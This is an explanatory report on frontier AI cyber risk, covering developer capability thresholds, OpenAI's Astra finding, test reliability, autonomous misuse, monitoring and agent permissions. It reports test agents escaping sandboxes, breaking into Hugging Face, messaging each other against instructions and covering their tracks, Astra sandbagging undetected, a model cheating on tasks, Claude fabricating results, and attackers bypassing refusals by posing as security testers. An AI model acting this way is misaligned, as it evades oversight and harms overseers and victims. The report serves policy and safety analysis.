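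The next step is to find out what currently stops attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes how companies do this for cyberattacks by listing the steps an attacker has to complete, called the "kill chain", and looking for those that most attackers cannot manage. Plenty of people can write a deceptive email, but far fewer can find a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. A model therefore removes a bottleneck if it does this for attackers, but not if it only improves their emails. Nearly every company in the Forum mentions zero-days in its threshold, and most also include attacks that a system carries out from start to finish without human help.

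The developer then needs tests for the ability it has identified. Those in use for cyber include:

- capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text
- cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to string many steps together
- red-teaming by security experts, who try to get new attacks out of the model
- controlled trials, which compare people who have the model with people who have only a search engine or other existing tools

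A model's score depends on how hard the tester tries, and an attacker may try very hard. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses, on its highest settings and with the best scaffolds available. If it plans to publish the weights, it may also fine-tune the model, as outsiders could. Capability testing answers one objection to compute thresholds, because the developer can test the whole agent, including its tools and the computation it uses when it runs. OpenAI treats even the best single result as a lower bound on the model's capability, since somebody may later build a better scaffold.

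Developers also need a safety margin, because models improve between rounds of tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds", which should give warning before a model reaches the actual capability threshold. It is hard to know how wide the margin should be. An early version of Anthropic's policy called for a buffer covering a sixfold scale-up. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its 2024 tests in one area were not designed to establish that buffer. It could not predict a buffer with confidence using its methods, so it used rough predictions.

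Finally, the developer decides which safeguards a model needs once it reaches the threshold. Limiting access is only one option. Under OpenAI's framework, the company can argue that malicious users will not cause severe harm because the model reliably refuses to help them, because monitoring will stop them in time, or because only trustworthy people have access. A model with a dangerous ability can therefore be available to everyone if refusals and monitoring work well enough, but otherwise the company has to choose its users more carefully.

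### What the current thresholds trigger

The three frameworks differ most on cyberattacks. The table uses the latest published versions, from April 2025 for OpenAI, April 2026 for Google DeepMind and July 2026 for Anthropic.

| Developer | Cyber threshold | What it triggers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Strong safeguards against misuse before outside release | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
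| OpenAI, Critical | The model finds and exploits zero-days in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Safeguards during development too; a halt to development until the company has specified them | The same |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | A safety case, meaning a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before outside release | An internal governance body |
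| Anthropic | None | No specific requirement | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for AI systems that could sabotage the organisations relying on them, and for automated research. Anthropic and OpenAI are closer on weapons than on the other risks. Anthropic's lower weapons threshold concerns a model that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's High threshold also concerns help for novices. Anthropic responds with classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges, and exempts some trusted users from them. Those users can therefore get answers that the public cannot, even when both use the same model.

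Anthropic now commits to less when a model crosses a capability threshold. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if it was far enough from the thresholds or already had the required safeguards. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which the company "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

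The other two frameworks also make some allowance for what competitors have released, so the same measured ability can lead to different access. If a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own safeguards. It must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. Google DeepMind considers whether similar models are already public and how widely it plans to release its own, so a model might be acceptable for a few private testers but not for everyone.

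### The Astra finding

OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold, Critical, for the first time in the summer of 2026. In July, models it was testing escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra, a more capable model still in development, was not involved, but on August 7 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Axios reported the news first, in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

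OpenAI spent the next few weeks gathering evidence on whether Astra had the capability it could not rule out, and *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the results. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws, but the score was less informative because Astra might have seen solutions during training. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra succeeded far more often than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used much less text. It also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test.

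Security experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. It wrote an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a certain file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account complete control. On September 1, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

The experts' results are more convincing than the benchmark scores. A working exploit for an unknown flaw proves that the model can produce one, whatever it saw in training. But the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and the published examples involve only a few pieces of software. No score could settle whether the model met the threshold, and OpenAI based its conclusion on the evidence as a whole.

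Many of OpenAI's changes applied to its own laboratories. After the Hugging Face incident, it stopped some training for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it then required stronger isolation for programs that run code written by models, and monitored Astra whenever the model used tools. The monitoring added about 20% to the computation it covered. Work that did not meet the new standards stayed on hold, and the largest training run did not restart until August 28.

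The threshold also led OpenAI to restrict some of Astra's abilities. The company trained Astra to resist jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. In OpenAI's cyber tests, Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI applied stricter refusals to accounts it considered higher-risk. It released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, but at first only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work.

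Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is debatable. The framework called for halting development until the company had specified safeguards for the Critical level, and OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already objected that the company had not worked out its response to Critical abilities. When Astra approached the Critical level, OpenAI was still writing the requirements. It paused a good deal of work, but some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. In its defence, a complete halt would also have stopped the tests that determined what Astra could do. OpenAI also did slow down, whereas Anthropic, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, had decided days earlier that its existing safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

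### What the tests can get wrong

Astra was in some ways an easy case, because success is easier to interpret than failure. A model may fail because it lacks the ability or because the test is poor. Anthropic has admitted that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or sampling several answers and keeping the best, though it thought the resulting error was probably small. Developers also give their agents different tools, which makes their results difficult to compare, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges.

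Tests can also exaggerate a danger when they are easier than a real attack. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent knows exactly what it is looking for, while a real attacker often doesn't. A cyber range may have no defenders trying to remove the intruder. A weak scaffold has the opposite effect, making the model look less able than it is, but evaluators can't assume that these errors cancel out.

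Chance is another source of error. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a success rate of 50%, and the model solves 18 of 40 tasks, or 45%. If the tasks are independent and the model's true success rate is p, the standard error of a score on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p near 0.5 and n = 40, this is √(0.25/40), or about 8 percentage points. A model with a true rate of 50% would solve 18 tasks or fewer in nearly a third of tests, so the developer cannot conclude from a score of 45% that the model is below the threshold. The developer would need about 400 tasks for a gap of 5 points to equal two standard errors. OpenAI's new exploit test had 20 tasks, which gives a standard error of about 11 points at the same success rate.

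A safety margin reduces missed detections but causes more false alarms. If the developer set an alert at 35%, a model with a true rate of 50% would score at or below it only about 4% of the time. But a model with a true rate of 40%, which is under the real threshold, would score above 35% about two times in three, so the developer would restrict or re-examine many models that did not need it. These figures also exclude errors from weak scaffolds and unrealistic tasks, which more tasks of the same kind would not reduce.

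Some thresholds are too vague for any score to settle. Companies refer to "significant" or "meaningful" help to an attacker, and the Frontier Model Forum accepts that they must judge what counts. Anthropic had a similar problem with automated AI research. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold at the time, but conceded that this was becoming hard to rule out and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. A model may also behave differently when it is being tested, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected when testers pushed it to.

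Judgement matters more because the companies grade themselves. At OpenAI, leadership can reject the safety group's recommendation. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the report both covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and omits important information, or if a trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review. A company that has spent a fortune on a model has an obvious reason to find that it falls just short of a threshold. Some outside checks exist, including a classified US government test of cyber abilities, but the frameworks leave the final decision to the developer. The Astra finding shows that a company can rule against its own commercial interest, but not how often companies decide the other way, since a model that falls just short rarely makes the news.

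Defenders of capability thresholds can accept all of this and still prefer them to size thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies combine several kinds of test instead of trusting one. If three tests each missed a dangerous model 20% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would miss it less than 1% of the time. The real figure would be higher because the errors overlap. The same weak scaffold, for example, could spoil every test. But testers can improve a scaffold or bring in outside experts, while they have no similar way to make a parameter count more informative. OpenAI could not have learned from it whether Astra could break into a browser, or which of its abilities to withhold.

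The harm from a mistake also depends on how the developer releases the model. A company that discovers a dangerous ability after release can still tighten the safeguards on a hosted model, but it cannot recall downloaded weights. A model intended for download therefore needs a wider safety margin than a hosted model with the same scores.

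## What does autonomy add to the risk of misuse?

Suppose two models score the same on every test of hacking skill, but one answers questions in a chat window and the other runs in a scaffold that lets it use a computer for hours. A malicious user who asks the first model how to break into a company's network gets a description, but still has to install tools, interpret error messages, choose what to try next, and repeat all of it for the next company. With the second model, the user names a target and a goal, and the agent carries out most of these steps.

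Toh and Jain place systems on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 4. At level 0 a system only responds to prompts. At level 2 it carries out multi-step plans with human checkpoints, at level 3 it works for long periods with authority to act on the outside world, and at level 4 it can acquire resources or start further agents. They would treat the top two levels more strictly because autonomy "multiplies the consequence of any single misuse or malfunction", but they don't measure this effect. Malfunctions, in which an agent does harm that nobody asked for, are a separate problem from misuse. Of the factors in deliberate misuse, autonomy may have the least effect on the damage from a single success.

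### Four factors

A simple formula for the expected harm from misuse is

H = N × k × p × D

where N is the number of people who try, k is the number of attempts each person makes, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the average damage per success. To take invented figures, suppose 1,000 people make two attempts each, with a 1% chance of success and $100,000 of damage per success. The expected harm is $2 million. If autonomy merely doubles each factor, the harm rises 16-fold, to $32 million.

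The formula treats all attackers the same. A better estimate would be the sum of separate products for bored teenagers, criminal gangs and state agencies, because the few most skilled attackers probably also cause the most damage when they succeed.

The number of people willing and able to carry out an attack depends partly on how much skill it takes. A model that only gives advice helps only people who can follow it, whereas an agent may be able to carry out the attack with little more than a goal from the user. Autonomy therefore adds people who already wanted to attack but lacked the skill. How many it adds is uncertain, since most people who lack the skill to rob a company also have no wish to.

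An agent can also replace accomplices, who might refuse or go to the police. If ten helpers each have an independent 5% chance of exposing a plan, it has a 60% chance (0.95^10) of staying secret. With two helpers, the chance is 90%. Using a hosted model brings back some of this risk, because the model may refuse and the company may be watching. Even Astra let 8.5% of forbidden requests through in OpenAI's jailbreak tests. If each rephrased request independently had that chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 59% of the time, but the company would also see the failures and could close the account. Someone who runs downloaded weights with the safeguards removed faces neither refusals nor monitoring by the company.

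Autonomy may most affect the number of attempts each person can make. A human intruder can concentrate on only a few networks at once, but because an agent is software, its user can run as many copies as they can pay for.

The damage from a successful attack depends mainly on the target. An agent that searches stolen files quickly may increase the damage somewhat. But if autonomy mostly brings in novices who attack small, badly protected firms, the average damage per successful attack could fall even as the total rises.

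### Thirty steps in a row

The remaining factor, the chance of success, depends on how reliably an agent gets through a long task. In the simplest model, one failed step ends the attempt, and each of n steps succeeds independently with probability q, so the whole task succeeds with probability q^n. For a 30-step task, increasing q from 90% to 99% raises the chance of success from about 4% to about 74%, making the agent about 17 times as likely to finish.

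An attacker with the weaker agent can run it repeatedly. If a single run succeeds with probability P, the chance of at least one success in m independent runs is 1 − (1 − P)^m. For P = 4.2% and m = 20, this is about 58%.

A weak model gains much less from repetition. One that gets 70% of steps right would finish a 30-step task about once in 44,000 runs, so twenty runs hardly help. On a three-step task, though, it would succeed about a third of the time. Long attacks take ability as well as autonomy, so a small model with a lot of autonomy is mainly a worry for short, repetitive misuse, such as sending scam messages.

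Real agents also recover from some errors. If an agent with 90% reliability per step detects every failed step and retries it once, its reliability per step rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 99%. If it detects only half its failures, its reliability rises to 94.5%.

| Reliability per step | Recovery | Finishes a 30-step run | At least one success in twenty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | None | 0.002% | 0.05% |
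| 90% | None | 4% | 58% |
| 90% | Notices half its failures, retries once | 18% | 98% |
| 90% | Notices all its failures, retries once | 74% | Nearly 100% |
| 99% | None | 74% | Nearly 100% |

Recovering from failed steps can therefore improve an agent's results as much as using a far better model would. But this works only if the agent can try again, which it may not be able to do after locking an account or setting off an alarm.

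The last column of the table depends on the runs being independent, and they often aren't. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that took human experts between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on that last group, its average success rate is 50%. Twenty independent runs at that rate would make success on any task almost certain, but the agent would still fail about a third of the tasks, however often it tried.

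This matters most to attackers who have a single target. A spy who wants one particular company's secrets may fail in the same way twenty times. A thief who will take money from anyone can try twenty companies with different weaknesses, so the 58% figure is closer to the truth for the thief. Even these attempts are not fully independent, because companies often use the same software.

Steps also differ in difficulty. An agent that completes each of 29 steps with 99.9% reliability and the remaining one with 5% has about a 5% chance of completing the whole task, much like the agent that completes every step with 90% reliability. But if a skilled person takes over the one hard step, the chance can rise to as much as 97%. A few minutes of expert help may therefore raise the chance of success more than a good deal of extra autonomy would.

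### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group that was sharing the work of breaking into organisations with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

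The group had built its own software, which divided each attack into small tasks and passed them to several copies of the model. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work, such as surveying networks, finding weaknesses and sorting stolen data. People chose the targets and approved the move from surveying to breaking in, the use of stolen login details, and the final choice of what to take. On the scale that Toh and Jain use, this is closer to level 2 than to level 4.

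In one example Anthropic gives, an agent spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. At ten minutes per target, one person could review all 30 targets in five hours. So the group kept control of the important decisions and could still attack many organisations at once (the k in the formula).

Claude's safeguards delayed the group but did not stop it. Its members got past the refusals by posing as employees of security firms doing authorised tests. Anthropic eventually detected the group through its sustained activity and banned the accounts as it found them over the next ten days.

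Claude also often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, for instance reporting login details that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. The agent does not notice these errors, so it cannot recover from them by itself. Anthropic considered them an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The account warrants some caution. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that outside investigators could check. It inferred the 80–90% share from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, without explaining how it turned these into a percentage. Anthropic takes the peak rate of several operations per second as proof that the model was acting autonomously. That rate does rule out a person typing each request, but an ordinary script can send requests just as quickly, so speed alone doesn't show how much the model decided. Anthropic also sells AI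 to defenders and urges them to adopt more of it. On the other hand, it had little to gain from admitting that its product broke into government agencies and fabricated results.

Anthropic says most of the attack happened "without human intervention". This phrase is also easy to misread, because people made the most important decisions even though the agent did most of the work.

### Government tests of cyber ability

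The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has more controlled evidence. It builds cyber ranges and lets an agent attack them without human help. One range, The Last Ones, is a small company network that takes 32 steps to capture completely. The institute estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test. The model, which Anthropic had withheld from general release, succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. No model had solved any tasks at that level before April 2025.

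A month later the institute tested a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished three of ten attempts on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates industrial control systems and that the earlier version had never completed. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and one failure ended a run, three successes in ten would imply about 96.3% reliability per step, and six in ten about 98.4%. Ten attempts are too few to measure either rate well, but the calculation shows that a small improvement in reliability per step can double the number of finished attacks.

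In December the institute published results from Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

| Range | Model | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, May version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, April version | None |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, May version | 3 of 10 |
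| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The results therefore show what the agents can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. Twelve successes in twelve runs also does not show that an agent would always succeed, because one with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all twelve about one time in twenty.

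The cost of a run limits how many attempts someone can afford. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the median successful run cost about $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, down from $429 with GPT-6 Astra. At the lower price, $10,000 would pay for nearly 60 runs. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The range was easier than a real network in some ways. It had automated controls, but no security team watched for intruders. The agents started without login details, but a configuration mistake gave them more access to internal systems than the testers intended, so the institute describes them as starting with a foothold. The next version of the range will test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that begin inside. The range was also harder in one way, because the agents had no internet access. The institute regards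 the results as a minimum, since more time or better prompting might take a model further.

The institute has had trouble keeping its forecasts up to date. In November 2025 it estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the doubling time to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

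### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR measures the length of task an agent can complete. It times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and runs the agent on each task six times. It then fits a curve to the results to estimate the agent's probability of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that probability is one half. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert two hours, though the agent may finish much sooner.

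METR does not count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. An attacker who sends an agent against a thousand easy targets relies on its ability to repeat work, while an attacker who wants to take over a single complicated network needs an agent that can complete long tasks.

By late 2026 the horizon had reached about a human work week. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, used a new set of tasks, some far longer than before. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra was among the models at this level and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours finishes tasks that take a human 40 hours half the time. If it were equally likely to fail in each hour's worth of human work, its chance of failure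 would be 1.7% per hour, and it would finish 13-hour tasks 80% of the time.

The trend is better established than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) re-analysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could become anything from 17 to 92 hours.

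Some tenfold increases in the length of tasks an AI can complete are also harder to achieve than others. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks between about two and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI, so going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

Long horizons were already difficult to measure before the November update. Only five of the 228 tasks in the older set took a person 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was also hard to measure because the model cheated on some tasks. The estimate was 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of the three estimates reliable.

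In the November tests, METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This weakness in judgement probably hinders attackers less than it does researchers. An intruder can check whether a password works, and reinforcement learning is good at teaching skills with checkable results. Deciding which stolen documents are valuable, or when to stop before someone notices, is harder to check. In the 2025 campaign, people made the final decisions about what to take.

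### Fraud and biology

Most evidence about autonomous misuse concerns hacking, partly because testers can build a harmless copy of a company network. For other kinds of misuse, the four factors at least suggest where autonomy would matter.

In fraud, autonomy would mainly raise the number of attempts. A swindler has to spend time talking to each victim, and most conversations lead nowhere. Suppose one in a thousand ends with a payment. A person who manages 20 conversations a day would expect one payment every 50 days, while agents holding 2,000 a day would bring in two payments a day. The victims are different people, so the swindler learns little from one refusal about how the next victim will respond. The task is also fairly short, so a small model might do it well enough.

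Biological weapons are nearly the opposite case, because an agent can read papers and plan experiments, but somebody still has to do the laboratory work. If ten of 30 steps need practical skill and a novice gets each right 80% of the time, the chance of success is only 11% even if an agent does the other 20 perfectly. A chatbot that corrected the novice's laboratory mistakes might help more than an agent that worked alone at a computer. This would change if the agent could control an automated laboratory. Because the damage could be enormous, a small rise in the chance of success may matter more in biology than a large rise in fraud.

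### Why the effect may be smaller than the tests suggest

The 2025 campaign is poor evidence that agents turn novices into capable attackers, because the group was well funded, built its own scaffold and checked the agent's work. Anthropic's statement that less experienced groups can now "potentially" mount such attacks is a prediction. However, the group relied mostly on ordinary open-source tools and wrote its own code to connect them to the model. Building such a scaffold takes skill, but anyone can copy it afterwards, so the need for skill may protect people only until somebody shares a good scaffold.

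A stronger objection is that agents may fail against well-defended targets. Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score for evading detection rose only from 51% to 52%. The AI Security Institute's April tests did not penalise agents for setting off alarms.

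The risk of detection compounds over many steps, as errors do. If each of 30 steps had a 5% chance of alerting a team that would then shut the intruder out, even an agent that never made a technical mistake would finish only 21% of its attacks. An agent that solves every run on an unmonitored test range might therefore fail most of the time on a monitored network. At $168 a run, some attackers would accept those odds, but each failure warns the defenders and may help them identify the attacker.

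Familiar tests can also overstate a model's ability. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra had a perfect score on the original ExploitBench but scored 39% on the version that OpenAI rebuilt with recent flaws. A 39% success rate is still high for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

The gap between benchmarks and practice seems even wider for ordinary office work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared task lengths extrapolated from METR's benchmark with those OpenAI and Google reported from their internal work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's tasks, and none met its standard for an employee. The gap may be smaller for attackers, because much of their work has a checkable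 result and not all of it needs to be good.

Defenders can use the same agents, which lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. If agents gave attackers ten times as many attempts but helped defenders cut the success rate to a tenth, the expected harm would not change. Anthropic makes this argument for releasing capable models, and its own investigators used Claude to analyse the data from the 2025 campaign.

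The argument works best for organisations that can act on what an agent finds. A software company can use one to find a flaw and write a fix, but its customers remain exposed until they install it, and an attacker needs only one who hasn't. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience immediately (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A large bank can probably do so within weeks, but a small hospital with one overworked technician may take much longer, even if it has the same agent as the attacker.

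## Should the limits fall on the model or on what the agent may do?

An agent does damage through the accounts, tools and networks it can reach. Whoever runs the agent can limit these without changing the model. Some critics of access restrictions conclude that rules should govern an agent's permissions and uses rather than who may have the model.

### Why context matters

In *AI safety is not a model property*, published on AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a model usually lacks the information it would need to tell good uses from bad ones. A phishing email may look like any other email about an urgent deadline. The harm comes from the malicious web page it links to, which the attacker doesn't have to show the model. A model that refused to write such emails would have to refuse a lot of marketing as well. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences where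 attacks arrive, for instance in email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

They wrote in 2024, mostly about models that produce text. An agent often has more of the context. If it writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords, it has all the evidence of fraud. But an attacker can still hide the purpose by splitting the work into innocent-looking tasks, as the espionage group did with Claude Code in 2025, so the argument partly holds.

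Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) similarly argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that an agent's risks depend on its environment, tools and permissions, while the EU AI Act treats models and systems as finished products whose risks stay fairly stable. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) classifies an agent as a system rather than a model, so the legal duties that apply to it depend largely on its intended use.

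Classifying uses is difficult too. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not clearly place nearly 40% in the Act's risk categories. An agent that analyses leases, for example, might move into the high-risk category once someone uses it in a lawsuit. Rules about permissions avoid some of this difficulty because they can apply to a payment or a file regardless of the agent's overall purpose.

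### How to limit an agent

Most proposals start from least privilege, the principle that a person or program should have only the access its current job requires. Computer scientists stated it in the 1970s, but companies settled for assigning permissions by role because nobody could reset each employee's permissions for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle because their tasks arrive as text, which software can use to work out the permissions each task needs.

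Take an agent that pays a company's bills. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which the company could restrict it:

- the tools it can see (the payment system, but not the personnel files)
- the steps at which it can use them (no payments while it is still reading invoices)
- the details of each action (payments to approved suppliers only)
- the data it gets back (the amount due, but not an employee's home address)
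- the authority it can pass to a helper agent (only what the helper's part of the job needs)

Spending and rate limits cap how much an agent can lose. If it can pay at most $2,000 at a time and 20 times a day, it cannot lose more than $40,000 in a day. This holds whether the agent malfunctions or follows instructions that a fraudster has hidden in an invoice. If a person also has to approve every payment above $500, the agent can lose at most $10,000 a day without anyone's consent. Both limits are necessary, because an agent with no daily limit could avoid approval by splitting a large payment into as many $500 payments as it needed. But approval only works if the person checks each payment carefully, and someone who has to approve 500 a day will probably stop reading them.

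Isolation is a broader limit, which keeps the agent on a computer with restricted access to files and networks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* assigns isolation to cloud platforms and asks deployers to decide which actions require fresh authorisation.

Actual permissions are often looser. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an experiment with 544 scenarios in which six of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that the person setting the permissions may be an ordinary user with no security training.

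Individually harmless permissions can also be dangerous in combination. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) describes an agent that cannot open sensitive data itself but can approve another agent's access to it. A reviewer who checks each agent's permissions separately could easily miss the risk.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Other people also need to know what agents are doing. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines three ways to find out. An agent identifier is a label attached to an agent's requests or other outputs. It can show only that an agent is involved, or it can link to a record of the agent's user, developer, permissions and test results. A bank could refuse requests from agents that lack an identifier. Real-time monitoring looks for forbidden actions as they happen, and could pause an agent until its user confirms a large transaction.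 Activity logs record what an agent received and did, so that investigators can trace the cause of an incident.

A filter can monitor an agent's actions without keeping a log, which matters to businesses with confidential material. If an agent handles most of a person's affairs, its log is close to a record of that person's life, and a government or company could abuse it. Chan and colleagues therefore want the amount of data collected to depend on the risk, and they call for more research instead of immediate adoption.

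### Punishing harmful use

The venture capital firm a16z wants lawmakers to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than model development. It argues that American law doesn't dictate how to build a computer but does prohibit using one to hurt people. a16z invests in AI start-ups, so it benefits from light rules on developers. Its later agenda for Congress also starts with punishing harmful uses, but lists protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks as a separate item.

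US policy already includes part of this approach. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It specifically mentions people who use agents to obtain data unlawfully for a later crime. The order creates no new offence. It relies on existing laws against computer fraud, identity fraud and wire fraud, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

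Punishment places no burden on honest users, but it comes after the harm and requires an offender whom the police can identify and arrest. Prosecutors are unlikely to reach a group working for a foreign government. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that if agents committed 10,000 successful frauds in a day, the police would have to respond to each one, while the developer might face no consequences. Use-based law works better with the identifiers and logs that Chan and colleagues describe, because these would make offenders easier to trace.

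### The incidents of July to September 2026

Several test agents broke into real organisations in 2026, and these incidents show how the various limits work when nobody intends any harm.

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, 198 of which its models had never solved. The agents had no direct internet access, only a service for installing software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they exploited previously unknown flaws in that service to reach the internet and looked for solutions to the exercises. They also used the service to exchange messages, though they were supposed to work separately, and in July they broke into Hugging Face.

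Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) found that they had used four accounts on four other services. KSL's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*, citing investigations by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, reports that about 700 agents took part and often tried to cover their tracks.

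OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. On July 30 it described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and in September it added a fourth. In each case Anthropic had told the model it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic did not name the victims.

| Model | What happened |
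|---|---|
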